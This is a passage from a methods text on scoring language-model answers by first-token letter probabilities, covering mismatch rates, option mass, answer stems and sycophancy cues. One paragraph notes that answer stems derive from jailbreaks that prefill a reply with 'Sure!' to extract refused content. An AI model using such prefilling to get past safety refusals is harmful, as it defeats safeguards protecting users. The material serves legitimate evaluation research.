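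Part of a mismatch rate can come from reading the probabilities one or two tokens before the answer letter. *Look at the Text* reports that the Llama 2 models always began with a space token and that Gemma usually repeated "Answer:" before its letter. When the researchers read the second token for Llama 2 and the third for Gemma, the letter answers read this way were slightly more stable, but still less stable than the written answers.

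When asked whether it had a favourable opinion of the European Union, a model replied that it had no personal opinions and offered to help find information. Human annotators labelled this reply with the survey's "Refused" option. The first-token probabilities still ranked the option letters, so the question counted as a mismatch unless the letter for "Refused" ranked first. MMLU has no "Refused" option, so a refusal there can never match.

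First-token probabilities could be a seriously misleading measure of bias if the cue concerns a sensitive subject. A user's stated opinion might raise the probability of the letter that agrees with it while the model still refuses to answer in writing. The probability shift would then indicate agreement that doesn't appear in the written answer.

An option letter can also be an ordinary word. Cappelletti and colleagues give the example "A possible answer could be C", where the first token matches option A but the model chooses C. The problem mainly affects A, although "I" would cause the same problem in a test with nine or more options. It also inflates the probability of A before the options are ranked, because that probability includes every reply that begins with "A" as an article.

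Cappelletti and colleagues looked for signs of this by counting the different tokens that came right after an option letter at the start of a reply. A letter meant as an answer usually precedes a full stop or a bracket, while an article can precede almost any noun or adjective. They divided the count by the share of replies that opened with a letter. On MMLU the result was 7.86 for Microsoft's Phi-4 and 0.30 for Qwen-2-7B, so Phi-4's opening letters had far more varied continuations. This evidence is indirect, since a model may also follow an intended answer with various explanations.

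A model's first-token answer can copy the letter in a prompt's example. Wang and colleagues included a dummy question with "Answer: C" to show the models the answer format. With that template, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 gave C the highest first-token probability among the answer letters on about 85% of questions, compared with 32.1% when the instruction only asked for a reply that started with a letter. Its written answers were spread much more evenly over the options. When the researchers changed the template to "Answer: A/B/C", both kinds of answer shifted toward A and B.

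Copying the C wouldn't cause a mismatch under greedy decoding if the model also wrote it. The reply probably opened with another token, such as the space that Llama 2 models put first, so the template mainly raised C's probability relative to the other letters without determining the reply. For five of the six models, the template produced more mismatches than the instruction to start with a letter, so showing an example of the format can make letter ranking less valid than giving a plain instruction does.

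Cue experiments could be misleading in the same way. Like a cue, the template contains an option letter that has no bearing on the question. For this model, the template shifted the letter ranking much more than it shifted the written answers, so a study that measured only the letter ranking would have found a very large bias.

### Evidence from newer models

The rates above are for models released in 2023 and early 2024. For later models that answer without a stem, much of the evidence is about the first token or overall accuracy, so it is only indirect evidence of how often the first-token and written answers disagree.

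In 2025, Cappelletti and colleagues measured how often a model's most probable first token in response to a multiple-choice question was a valid option letter, allowing for up to two spaces or line breaks before it. On MMLU, the share was 85.9% for Qwen-2-7B, 27.6% for Mistral-Nemo-12B, 10.7% for Phi-4 and 9.5% for Llama-3.1-8B. It was zero for both Gemma models they tested, which always opened with "The".

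These shares can differ greatly from mismatch rates. On SciQ, a set of science questions, Llama-3.1-8B opened with a letter only 2.4% of the time, yet its top-ranked letter was correct on 97.1% of questions. If its written answers were equally accurate, the mismatch rate could be at most 5.8%, the sum of the two error rates, because two answers can disagree only where at least one is wrong. So the top-ranked letter can be a good answer even when every letter is improbable. The ranking is less dependable on hard or subjective questions, where high accuracy can't guarantee a low mismatch rate and a cue is most likely to change the answer. Some models also ranked improbable letters poorly. Gemma-2-9B scored 33.9% on MMLU by letter ranking.

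Marcuzzo, Zangari and colleagues (2025) compared two ways of scoring answers on a sample of 100 items from *MORABLES*, their benchmark of questions about the morals of fables. Llama 3.3 70B scored 70.0% when they took the first token it generated as the answer and 71.0% when they took the most probable letter. GPT-4o scored 83.0% and 81.5%, respectively. The differences are within the variation between runs. This is weak evidence of agreement because two methods can have similar accuracy but give different answers to individual questions, and neither method used a full written reply.

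*Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) reports that the tuned Gemma4-31B gave its most probable opening token an average probability of 0.995 on GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems. When the researchers forced the model to begin with less probable tokens, down to the twentieth choice, its final answers remained about as accurate. In the base version, accuracy fell from 70.0% with the most probable opening token to 55.3% with the twentieth. These problems have no option letters, so the result doesn't directly measure how often first-token and written answers disagree. But if a tuned model opens its replies to lettered questions with a similarly probable token that isn't an option letter, all the option letters together may share half a percent of the probability or less.

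### A check with 98.5% agreement

In an October 2026 study, Yao and colleagues found that the first-token answer and the written answer almost always agreed. They read the letter probabilities at the answer slot, let the model continue greedily from the same position, and extracted the letter it wrote. The most probable letter matched the written letter in at least 98.5% of cases for nearly every combination of checkpoint, prompt format and dataset. A few of the detailed results are slightly lower, such as 97.7% for the Llama-3.1 base model on TruthfulQA, because the study counts ties separately there.

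Two base models were exceptions. The Mistral base model wrote no letter in up to a tenth of cases on the four-option datasets, and the Qwen2.5 base model did the same less often on one dataset. Models wrote a letter that differed from the first-token answer much less often. When the cue endorsed or mentioned an option, this happened in at most 0.9% of cases for any combination. In a separate comparison that included negated cues, such as "I think the answer is not B", the Mistral base model wrote a different letter in up to 2.6% of cases and no letter in up to 16%. The check covers biased prompts as well as neutral ones, which matters because a cue might change how a reply begins.

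This result is consistent with the rates above 50% from 2024, because the models began answering from different positions. Yao and colleagues told the models to answer with only a single letter, but that can't fully explain the difference, because Wang and colleagues also asked for only a single letter on MMLU and Llama 2 7B still had a mismatch rate of 51.4%. In Wang and colleagues' sample prompt, "Answer:" ended the user's message, so the model began its own turn and could open with "Sure!" or anything else. In Yao and colleagues' chat format, "Answer:" was already inside the reply, so a letter was the natural next token.

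Under greedy decoding from that point, the first letter written always matches the first-token answer if a letter is the most probable token. The 98.5% agreement therefore mainly shows that a letter was nearly always the most probable token at that answer slot. This is what the researchers needed to establish for their measurements, but it doesn't show that the same models would choose the same options if they wrote the whole reply themselves.

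Other differences may have contributed. The 2026 checkpoints come from newer model families than Llama 2, and they were asked factual questions, which gave them less reason to refuse. No experiment here moved "Answer:" while keeping the models and questions fixed, so it is unknown how much of the improvement came from each change. The prompt is still the most direct explanation, because putting "Answer:" in the reply leaves no room for a conversational opening.

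Yao and colleagues also note that their check compares the ranking only with the first letter written, and a longer reply might reach another answer. They looked for replies that name a letter and then argue against it, as in "A is incorrect, the answer is C", and found them in at most 0.2% of single-turn cases. Conversations were less reliable. The OLMo-2 base model stopped answering with a letter in the second turn, so they excluded it from that part of the study. They did not test models that reason before answering, which might choose a different letter after working through the question than the one they would write immediately after "Answer:".

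## Checking and repairing the answer slot

Letter ranking returns an answer to every question, even when the model is about to write something other than an option letter. A researcher can detect this by recording the option mass and can often correct it with an answer stem.

### Option mass and renormalisation

Option mass is the total probability of the option letters before rescaling. Dividing each letter's probability by the option mass gives its renormalised value. The table compares two invented models on the planet question.

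| | About to write a letter | About to write "Sure" | Renormalised, both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Mars | 0.049 | 0.0000005 | 0.05 |
| B. Saturn | 0.294 | 0.0000030 | 0.30 |
| C. Jupiter | 0.588 | 0.0000060 | 0.60 |
| D. Neptune | 0.049 | 0.0000005 | 0.05 |
| Option mass | 0.98 | 0.00001 | 1 |

Suppose a cue swaps the probabilities of B and C in both models. The renormalised probability delta is +0.30 for each, but in the first model about 29 more replies in 100 would open with B, while in the second only one reply in 100,000 opens with any letter. The log-odds shift does not reveal this difference either. It is 1.39 for both models, because dividing two probabilities by the same number leaves their ratio unchanged.

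The raw probability delta does show the difference, but an option's raw probability also rises when a cue merely makes the model more likely to open with a letter. This is because the raw probability is the option's renormalised probability times the option mass.

The choice between raw and renormalised values can reverse a conclusion. Karmakar and Chatterjee calculated calibration error both ways for 125 combinations of model, test and prompt. Calibration error is the average gap between the probability a model assigns to its answers and its accuracy. The two versions differed by 0.149 on average. For Mistral 7B on one test of sentiment in film reviews, the error was 0.891 with raw probabilities and 0.066 with renormalised ones, so the model looked badly calibrated or well calibrated depending on the version used.

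Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, worked out when the probability outside the options is too small to matter. It cannot change the top option if

1 − option mass < p(top option) − p(second option)

They were concerned with synonyms that take probability from a listed answer, such as "bath" for "whirlpool bath", but the same arithmetic applies to replies that open with other words. In the first planet example, C had a probability of 0.50, B had 0.20 and tokens other than the letters had 0.20. Even if every reply that opened with one of those other tokens went on to choose B, B would reach only 0.40. C therefore remains the most likely answer, provided that replies opening with a letter don't switch to a different one.

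A high option mass shows that the model is using the right format, but not that it is answering the question. When Wiegreffe and colleagues gave six models the MMLU options without the question, the options received 67% of the probability on average, while accuracy was at most about 30%. Adding the question raised the mass by 3 percentage points and accuracy by about 12. Two of the models, GPT-3 curie and OPT 30B, were most accurate with the prompt format that gave the options the least mass.

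### A model that answers the wrong question

*Scoring the Wrong Question* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies a prompt that contains two tasks. A model first writes a note of at most 32 words about a passage from an English reading exam. A reader who sees only the note then answers a multiple-choice question about the passage. A forecaster sees the note and the question and estimates how many of 100 such readers would answer correctly, choosing from 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. The same model fills all three roles. In the forecaster's prompt, the quoted question ends with an instruction to answer with a letter, and the instruction to forecast follows.

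In one example, Qwen3-4B gave the letter A a probability that rounds to 1, and the five forecast numbers a combined probability of about five trillionths. When the researchers let the model continue, it wrote A and then, on the next line, 50. It had followed both instructions in order, but the scoring program had looked for the forecast at the position of the first answer.

The note in that example stated the correct letter, so the model might have copied it. Copying can't be the whole explanation, because a letter was also the most probable token in 58 of 60 cases where the note was about an unrelated passage.

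Guo and colleagues then tested seven models on 64 questions with one fixed note.

| Model | Questions with an answer letter as top token | Median option mass | Median option mass with an answer stem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 98% | 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.999 |
| Qwen3-8B | 95% | 8 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 0.9995 |
| Qwen3-14B | 97% | 1 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.99999 |
| Phi-3-mini | 98% | 0.0006 | 0.93 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 47% | 0.000003 | 0.99 |
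| Falcon 7B | 0% | 0.0001 | 0.53 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 72% | 0.39 | 0.89 |

To find out what triggered the letters, they deleted only the quoted question's instruction. A letter was then never the top token in the three Qwen3 models and almost never in SmolLM2 and Mistral. Deleting only the list of choices had much less effect, and a letter was still the top token on 67% to 89% of questions in the Qwen3 models, Phi-3 and SmolLM2. Phi-3 stopped producing letters only when they deleted both the instruction and the choices.

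Falcon's chat template ends without a space or line break, so the most probable next token was a space or line break. Adding a space to the prompt made the first token of a forecast number the most probable token on 63 of 64 questions. Mistral had the same problem in addition to its preference for letters, and adding the space removed nearly all of the letters too.

The low mass affected how well the forecasts ranked passages. Guo and colleagues measured this by AUC (area under the curve). Here, AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen passage whose reader was right has a higher forecast than one whose reader was wrong, with ties counting as half. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one 0.5. Over 240 passages, the average AUC of the three Qwen3 models was 0.4929, with a 95% interval from 0.439 to 0.546. Starting the reply with "Out of 100 such readers, about" raised the average to 0.6152.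 The interval for this gain of 0.122 is 0.045 to 0.199, although the interval for Qwen3-14B alone includes zero. In Llama 3 8B, the AUC rose from 0.523 to 0.604.

An AUC of 0.6152 is still weak, since it means the forecasts put about 62 pairs in 100 in the right order. The forecasts were also poor as probabilities. Their Brier score, the mean squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, improved from 0.475 to 0.254 in the Qwen3 models, but this is still slightly worse than the 0.25 that a constant forecast of 0.5 scores.

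A cue experiment has the same structure if its prompt quotes a lettered question along with its instruction, and then asks for a "Yes" or "No" on whether the user's answer is right. The model may begin with the planet's letter instead, and the experiment would then be comparing "Yes" and "No" using only the tiny probability left over.

### When a small mass still carries information

Guo and colleagues regard the options as lacking support at that position when the median option mass is below 0.5. This threshold is a convention, and Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues (2024) used a stricter one in *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts*. They asked models to complete sentences about drawing coloured marbles from a bag, and considered the split between two colours meaningful once their combined probability exceeded about 0.75. At 0.30, they considered it unclear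 whether the model had understood the task as intended.

A score that falls below the floor can still be useful. Guo and colleagues also examined lm-polygraph, a software library for estimating models' uncertainty. One of its methods prompts a model to judge whether its own answer is true or false, then measures the probability of "True". On 500 MMLU questions and 500 trivia questions, the three Qwen3 models were usually about to write something else, such as an answer letter or the label in front of "True". The median combined probabilities of "True" and "False" were at most 0.00000005.

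| Reading | AUC on MMLU | AUC on trivia |
|---|---|---|
| Raw probability of "True" | 0.503 | 0.473 |
| "True" renormalised against "False", same position | 0.660 | 0.860 |
| The two option labels after an answer stem | 0.632 | 0.868 |

After renormalising, these tiny probabilities ranked right and wrong answers well, about as well as probabilities measured after a stem. The raw probability failed partly because it also depends on the option mass. In Qwen3-4B, that mass tended to be lower when the model's MMLU answer was correct, which tended to lower the raw score for correct answers.

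The top-ranked answer letter can also stay the same when probabilities are read from the wrong tokens. In a test of the reader's task with Qwen3-4B, Guo and colleagues looked up each letter with a leading space at a position where the model would write it without one. The spaced letters had a median probability mass below 10⁻¹⁰, but the top-ranked letter was the same as for the unspaced letters on 96% of 240 questions.

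The forecasts were also renormalised, and their ranking was no better than chance. Low probability mass is therefore a reason to check further, but only comparing the score with the outcome of interest, which in a cue experiment is the written answer, can show whether the score is usable.

### Starting the reply with an answer stem

Cappelletti and colleagues tested answer stems on eight tuned models and 14 multiple-choice tests. They placed their default stem, "Given the question and the possible options, my answer is:", directly after the marker that opens the assistant's turn. They scored the letters in the usual way and again checked how often the most probable token was a valid option.

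| Model | Average gain in accuracy, 14 tests | Valid top token on MMLU, no stem | Valid top token on MMLU, with stem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | +25.9 points | 0% | 99.2% |
| Gemma-7B | +14.9 | 0% | 56.4% |
| Phi-4 | +7.3 | 10.7% | 41.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +6.0 | 9.5% | 99.3% |
| Zephyr-7B | +3.4 | 65.8% | 89.9% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | +3.0 | 27.6% | 61.9% |
| Qwen-2-7B | +2.4 | 85.9% | 97.0% |
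| Ministral-8B | +1.8 | 37.1% | 55.3% |

The stem did not always help. On Social IQa, a test of reasoning about social situations, it reduced the share of valid top tokens for Ministral from 94.3% to 71.5%. It also lowered Gemma-7B's accuracy on a test of moral decisions from 77.5% to 64.3%. Accuracy can rise even when the answer letters don't become the most probable tokens. In the table, Phi-4's accuracy on MMLU improved although its top token was still invalid on most questions.

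Asking for a letter in the prompt is simpler than using a stem, but less reliable. Adding "Please answer only with" and the list of options raised Gemma-2-9B's average accuracy by about 23 points, nearly as much as the stem did, but lowered Mistral-Nemo's by about 4 points. When Guo and colleagues put markers around the quoted question and asked Qwen3-4B not to answer it, the option mass stayed below 0.5 on 43 of 64 questions, compared with two when they used a stem.

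Stems also mostly improved calibration. Cappelletti and colleagues sorted predictions into groups of equal size and compared each group's average probability with its actual accuracy. The average gap between the two fell from 0.206 to 0.129 for Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU, and it fell in all 16 combinations of four models and four tests. The Brier score improved in 14 of the 16 and became slightly worse in the other two.

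They also let the models answer freely and used three other language models to identify the chosen options. Ranking letters after a stem was about as accurate as the free replies on most tests. The main exceptions were MathQA, a set of maths problems, and the harder part of a school science test. On these, the free replies were often more accurate, perhaps because writing gave the models room to reason. The comparison supports using stems to measure accuracy, but it is weaker evidence about individual answers, because the researchers compared overall scores and did not report how often the two methods gave different answers.

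A stem can also come after reasoning. Karmakar and Chatterjee asked five models to reason step by step, appended "Final answer:" to their reasoning, and restricted the next token to an option letter. Average accuracy was 80.8%, close to the 79.6% under prompts that did not request reasoning. The same replies had scored 14.2% when the program read only their first character. In a cue experiment, the letter probabilities after the stem would depend on the particular chain of reasoning before it, so a researcher would need several chains per prompt to estimate the cue's average effect.

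### What the stem itself may change

A stem makes the model commit to an answer. Users' questions are answered without one, so a model asked about Saturn might refuse, hedge, or correct the user before naming a planet. If the cue works mainly by changing whether the model objects, a measurement taken with a stem could miss most of the cue's effect.

The technique's origin supports this concern. Cappelletti and colleagues borrowed it from attacks on safety training, in which an attacker starts the model's reply with words such as "Sure!" to get content the model would otherwise refuse to produce. Because the technique can turn a refusal into compliance, it can change the content of a reply as well as its format.

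Guo and colleagues found that a stemmed answer can differ from a free one. They let four models continue from the original forecasting prompt and took the first permitted number each wrote. Qwen3-14B wrote 70 for 232 of the 240 passages, so its forecasts hardly distinguished one passage from another. The models' average AUC was 0.536 for the written numbers and 0.613 for the stemmed probabilities. Part of that gap may arise because the stemmed forecast is a weighted mean that can take any value between 10 and 90. Although the stem gave better forecasts, the written number is the right measure of what a user would see.

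The stem's influence may not cancel even when both prompts use the same stem. "My answer is" might encourage the model to rely on its own judgement, while "The correct option is" might draw its attention to the facts, and either could change how much weight it gives the user's guess. Neither Guo and colleagues nor Cappelletti and colleagues tested cues, so the size of any such effect is unknown.

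Wording appears to matter more on some kinds of question than on others. Cappelletti and colleagues tried ten stems, from "I choose:" to long phrases about careful reflection. Across these stems, the standard deviation of each model's accuracy was less than one percentage point on MMLU, but between 3 and 9 points on the test of moral decisions. They warn that longer stems may introduce unintended biases, so a short stem is the safer choice for a cue experiment. Repeating the measurement with a second wording would show whether the delta depends on the wording. A short stem also performed almost as well as a longer one in the forecasting task, where "Number:" gave the Qwen3 models an AUC of 0.6145, against 0.6156 for the full phrase.

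### Which token stands for an option

After "Answer:", a model usually continues with a space and a letter, often joined in one token. A researcher can end the prompt at the colon and look up the probability of " C", with its space, or put the space in the prompt and look up the probability of "C". *Mind the Gap* (Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and von der Wense, 2025) compares these conventions on 15 models. Keeping the space with the letter raised MMLU accuracy for every model, by 0.1 to 2.5 points. The largest difference it reports was just over 11 points, for the 72-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a text.

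Placing the space in the prompt or in the answer also changed the ranking of models. Llama 3.1 70B Instruct led on MMLU when the space was part of the prompt, and Qwen 2.5 72B led when it was part of the answer. Most models were better calibrated when the space and the label formed a single token. When the labels were numbers, Llama 3.1 8B had identical results either way, because its tokenizer splits a space and a digit into separate tokens.

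*Mind the Gap* recommends the joined token (the letter with its leading space), which is good advice after a colon. At the start of a chat turn, where the template often ends in a line break, the natural token is the bare letter. In the reader's task described above, for example, the joined tokens had almost no probability.

Another approach is to add up the probabilities of an answer's variants. Lovering and colleagues did this for "red", "Red" and both words with a leading space. For option letters, the sum should leave out the lower-case "a", which is more likely to be an article than an answer. The sum must also count each token only once. In one test by Guo and colleagues, counting a shared token once for every option gave an "option mass" of 4.985 instead of the correct 0.997.

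Options that begin with the same token can't be told apart by their first tokens. For example, " (A)" and " (B)" started with the same token in all 11 models whose vocabularies Guo and colleagues checked. This problem can occur even when the option mass is high. In a published prompt for rating summaries from 1 to 5, adding a space before each number raised the option mass in Qwen3-4B from 0.00001 to 0.994, but all five options then began with the same space token, so every summary received the same score. One solution is to move the shared token into the stem, for example by ending it with "The possible answer is (", so that each option begins with its letter.

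Software can also look up the wrong token if it tokenizes each option separately from the prompt. For Mistral, this gave an apparent option mass of 0.45 on the forecasting prompt, but that figure was the probability of a space. Tokenizing the prompt and option together gave an option mass of 0.000004.

### Interfaces that return only the top tokens

Karmakar and Chatterjee ran their models on their own hardware and requested the 200 most probable tokens at each answer slot. Commercial interfaces that supply probabilities typically return far fewer. When a model is confident in another answer under the neutral prompt, the option a cue names may be too improbable to appear in the list. Access varies between providers and between models from one provider, so it helps to check the current documentation before designing the experiment.

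An option missing from the list of top tokens still has a probability, which can't exceed that of the last token on the list or the total probability left over by the listed tokens. In *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation*, Jian, Mou and colleagues (2026) requested the top 20 tokens when they compared models' answers to survey questions with those of people in 59 countries. They kept the valid answer letters, used Santurkar and colleagues' method to fill in missing ones from the leftover probability, subject to a cap, and renormalised.

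Suppose an interface returns only the five most probable tokens for the planet question. Under the neutral prompt, C has 0.96, the least probable returned token has 0.002, and A is missing, so A's probability lies between 0 and 0.002. With a cue that names A, A has 0.10 and C has 0.85. The raw delta for A is therefore between 0.098 and 0.10, which is precise enough for most purposes. The log-odds shift of A against C is at least 4.0, but it would be 7.0 if A's starting probability were 0.0001, and it has no upper limit. A study that fills in 0.002 and averages the resulting shifts will understate the cue's effect on the options with the lowest starting probabilities. It is better to report these shifts as lower bounds.

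The option mass is also uncertain when the list is short. The listed letters give its minimum, and adding the leftover gives its maximum.

### Checks for both prompts

A cue can change how a reply begins, so checking only the neutral prompt is not enough. The procedure below is based mainly on the one Guo and colleagues recommend for single prompts.

1. Print the full text of both prompts after the software has applied the chat template. They should differ only in the cue, and should end in the same characters.
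2. Convert each option into tokens as a continuation of each prompt. Confirm that the first tokens are all different and that the program looks up the form the model would write, with or without a space.
3. For every question, record the option mass and the most probable token in the whole vocabulary, separately for the neutral and the biased prompt. Count the questions below 0.5 as well as taking the median. With a stem, Mistral's median in the forecasting test was 0.99, but seven of its 64 questions were still below 0.5 and the lowest had a mass of 0.002.
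4. On a sample of questions, let the model continue from the answer slot under both prompts and read what it writes. An unexpected top token might be the start of a refusal, an answer to a quoted question or just a missing space.
5. If the mass is low, add the missing space or a short answer stem to both prompts, then repeat the first four steps. Compare the stemmed answers with replies written without a stem if the aim is to predict what users will see.
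6. Report the raw and renormalised deltas along with the option mass under each prompt. Keep questions whose mass is low only under the biased prompt, or report them separately, because dropping them would select questions according to how the model responded to the cue.

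## Whether the probability shift predicts the change in written answers

Even when an answer slot passes every check, the probability delta can poorly predict how a cue changes written replies. The mismatch rate measures how often first-token and written answers disagree, but it doesn't measure whether they change by the same amount when a researcher adds a cue.

Agreement between the top-ranked letter and the written answer under a neutral prompt doesn't imply that a cue will shift both equally, or vice versa. Suppose B is the top-ranked letter on 30% of questions and the written answer on 10%, and a cue raises these shares to 45% and 25%. The shares still differ by 20 points, but both have risen by 15. Now suppose the two kinds of answer match on 98% of questions under the neutral prompt, and the cue leads the model to discuss the user's opinion in a third of its replies. The 98% match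 rate doesn't show which option those replies choose.

A low mismatch rate limits the error if it holds under both prompts. Under each prompt, the two methods can differ in how often they return B by no more than the mismatch rate, so the changes they measure between prompts can differ by no more than the sum of the two mismatch rates. If both rates are 1.5%, the changes can differ by at most 3 percentage points. That hardly matters for a shift of 30 points, but it could hide a shift of 2 points or make one appear where there is none.

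### Two factors that a cue can change

The probability that the written answer is option x depends on how the reply begins and on where it goes from there:

P(written = x) = sum over first tokens t of P(t) × P(written = x | t)

The sum runs over every token t that could start the reply. P(t) is the first-token probability of t, and P(written = x | t) is the probability that a reply starting with t gives x as its written answer. This is the law of total probability, so it holds for any model. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* splits a reply into its first token and its continuation in the same way. Reading the answer slot gives only P(t). The cue stays in the prompt while the model writes the rest, so it can also change P(written = x | t).

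In this invented example, every reply either opens with a letter and keeps it as the answer, or opens in prose.

| | Neutral prompt | Biased prompt | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option mass | 0.90 | 0.30 | −0.60 |
| B's share of the option mass | 0.20 | 0.60 | +0.40 |
| Raw probability of B | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0 |
| Share of prose replies that end in B | 0.20 | 0.10 | −0.10 |
| Probability that the written answer is B | 0.20 | 0.25 | +0.05 |

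The last row is 0.90 × 0.20 + 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.20 without the cue and 0.30 × 0.60 + 0.70 × 0.10 = 0.25 with it. The renormalised delta is eight times the change in written answers, while the raw delta is zero. Under the neutral prompt, the renormalised probability of B equals its written probability, so a researcher who checked only that prompt would not have found the discrepancy.

The 5 points come entirely from prose replies and are the net result of two opposite effects. The share of replies written in prose rises by 60 percentage points, and 15% of prose replies end in B when averaged across the two prompts, so this effect adds 9 points. The share of prose replies that end in B falls by 10 percentage points, and prose replies make up 40% of all replies on average, so this effect subtracts 4 points.

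The first-token probabilities in this example are compatible with very different written answers. If 60% of the prose replies under the biased prompt ended in B, the same share as among the letter replies, the written probability of B would be 0.60 and the renormalised delta would exactly match the change in written answers. If all the prose replies corrected the user, the written probability would be 0.18, slightly lower than without the cue.

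### When the errors cancel

The raw probability of B leaves out prose replies that end in B, but this error cancels in the delta if the cue has no effect on the prose replies. Suppose the option mass stays at 0.90 and 20% of prose replies still end in B, while B's share of the option mass rises from 0.20 to 0.60 as before. The probability that the written answer is B then rises from 0.20 to 0.56. This change of 0.36 equals the raw delta, because prose replies add 0.02 under both prompts. The renormalised delta of 0.40 is right only if B's share of the prose replies also rises by 0.40.

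A constant mismatch rate does not guarantee that the error cancels. On a two-option question, suppose that a reply ends on the other option with probability e, whichever option the first token favoured. Then:

change in written answers = (1 − 2e) × probability delta

With e at 0.10, a delta of 0.30 becomes a written change of 0.24. The probability shift is therefore larger than the cue's effect on written answers, but in the same direction. If e is the same for several cues, ranking them by delta gives the same order as ranking them by written change.

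That condition is doubtful when cues differ in how much they invite a response. A user who writes "I think the answer is B" gives the model an opinion to praise, question or correct before answering. A note lying on a desk gives it less to respond to. If the user's opinion makes the model reply in prose more often, comparing the two deltas may rank the cues' effects on written answers in the wrong order. The same can happen if one cue causes more refusals than the other.

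The check by Yao and colleagues shows a small sign of such a difference. The Mistral base model more often failed to write a letter on the set of cues that included negated ones, so the wording of a cue seems to affect whether this model gives a letter at all.

### No direct test with cues

No published study appears to have compared the probability shift that a cue causes with the change it causes in full written replies. Yao and colleagues come closest with a check that includes biased prompts, but they examined only the first letter of replies that were meant to be a single letter.

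The next best evidence comes from experiments that changed something other than a cue and measured the effect on both probabilities and written answers. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) varied the wording of the prompt, using 12 templates with different instructions, option labels and ways of requesting an answer. For multiple-choice tests, they scored four open models by the log-likelihood of the options, and separately had Gemini 2.0 Flash judge the written answers.

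On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma-2-9B's accuracy by log-likelihood ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points, compared with half a point for its judged written answers. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so some templates had probably moved the answer away from the position the program checked. The ranking of the four models was also more stable for written answers, with an average rank correlation between templates of 0.92, compared with 0.30 for log-likelihoods.

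The probability measure thus changed a lot, while written accuracy barely changed. But changes on individual questions can cancel out in overall accuracy. People graded Gemma-2's written answers to 50 questions from each test. For 86% of the ARC-Challenge questions, the answer was either right under all 12 templates or wrong under all 12, but this was true for only 52% of the questions from GPQA Diamond, a harder science test. A cue usually changes less of the prompt than a new template does, so the error in a cue experiment should be smaller.

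### Studies of social bias

Gao and Kreiss (2025), in *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, found a difference in the opposite direction, with counted choices moving more than probabilities. They described a person with a physical attribute, such as a moustache or long hair, and recorded whether six open models referred to that person as "he", "she" or "they". They varied whether the prompt mentioned gender and whether it included an instruction, as a test would.

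The probability measure took each pronoun's probability of being the first token after the prompt and rescaled these probabilities to sum to 1. The written-answer measure counted the pronouns chosen in ten replies of up to 50 tokens per prompt. Total variation distance measured how far each distribution moved between prompts. The choices moved more than the probabilities in all three types of task, and varied more from one attribute to another. The two measures showed similar relative patterns across the tasks.

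Gao and Kreiss attribute the larger movement to small shifts that tip a choice from one category to another. Sampling noise could be another cause. If a model picks "he" half the time and "they" half the time under both prompts, the true movement is zero, but the share of "he" will differ by 0.18 on average between two sets of ten replies. Averaging cancels this noise in a signed delta but not in a distance, which is never negative. Some of the gap may come from comparing a measure that has sampling noise with one that doesn't.

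They also checked the second factor in the identity, because a model might start with "they" and reveal a gender later, as in "They are a woman." This happened in 1.5% of the continuations, so the continuation rarely changed the answer given by the first pronoun. The rate was 0.95% when the prompt mentioned gender and 2.05% when it did not, so the prompt had a very slight effect on the continuation here, as well as affecting the first token.

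The comparison of the two measures excluded any setting in which more than 60% of the outputs contained no pronoun. These were the settings where a first-token reading was least likely to work.

*Textual Entailment and Token Probability as Bias Evaluation Metrics* (Felkner, Lim and May, 2025) compares two measures of the same stereotypes about LGBTQ+ people. The probability measure is the percentage of sentence pairs in which a model gives the stereotyped version a higher probability than a version about a majority group, so 50 is ideal. For the entailment measure, the model classifies whether a statement such as "Sarah lacks moral fiber" follows from a premise such as "Sarah is pansexual". The main entailment score is the percentage of cases in which the model rates this as more likely for the minority identity than for the majority one.

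The study measured both scores in nine models from the BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 families before and after further training meant to reduce bias, so changes in the scores can be compared as well as their levels. Training on social media posts from the community lowered the probability score in all nine models, by an average of 19 points. The entailment score fell in six models and rose in three, for an average drop of less than 2 points. In RoBERTa Base, the probability score improved from 69 to 54 while the entailment score worsened from 73 to 78.

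Across 18 versions of six of the models, the probability score explained at most a third of the variation in any of the entailment scores (R² = 0.328). But the entailment scores also agreed poorly with one another. Felkner and colleagues calculated them in eight ways, and only five of the 28 pairs had an R² above 0.5. A disagreement between two measures does not show which is wrong, and Felkner and colleagues recommend using both, along with tests of the actual application.

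Neither study measured the influence of a user's guess. The entailment study is further from a cue experiment because it scored whole sentences in older models, and its text measure is the output of an added classifier that needed its own training. But the studies show that an intervention can move a probability measure and a behavioural measure by different amounts, or in different directions, and this general point applies to cues. Probabilities moved more in two of these three comparisons and less in the other, so there is no standard correction factor for a delta.

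### Evidence from steering

Results from steering research are similarly mixed. Researchers often choose a steering vector by its effect on the probabilities of lettered options, then test whether it also changes free text.

*How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) reports that the effect on multiple-choice answers carried over to open-ended replies for sycophancy. The average sycophancy score in those replies was 1.35 when the vector pushed against sycophancy, 2.29 with no steering and 2.77 when the vector pushed toward it. For refusal, negative steering lowered the score from 2.62 to 2.25, but positive steering also lowered it, to 2.51. For hallucination, steering in either direction raised the score from 1.86 to about 2.08. Predictions based only on the multiple-choice results would have had the wrong direction for positive refusal steering and negative hallucination steering.

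*Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) found that steering vectors tested on structured personality questions had little visible effect on open-ended text. It suggests that personality may show only subtly in such text, or that the scenario may override the steering. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) found that the same method of building a vector did best on most datasets, whether measured by option probabilities or by GPT-4's ratings of open-ended replies on a scale of 1 to 10. This supports using option probabilities to rank methods, but it doesn't show that they predict how much the text will change.

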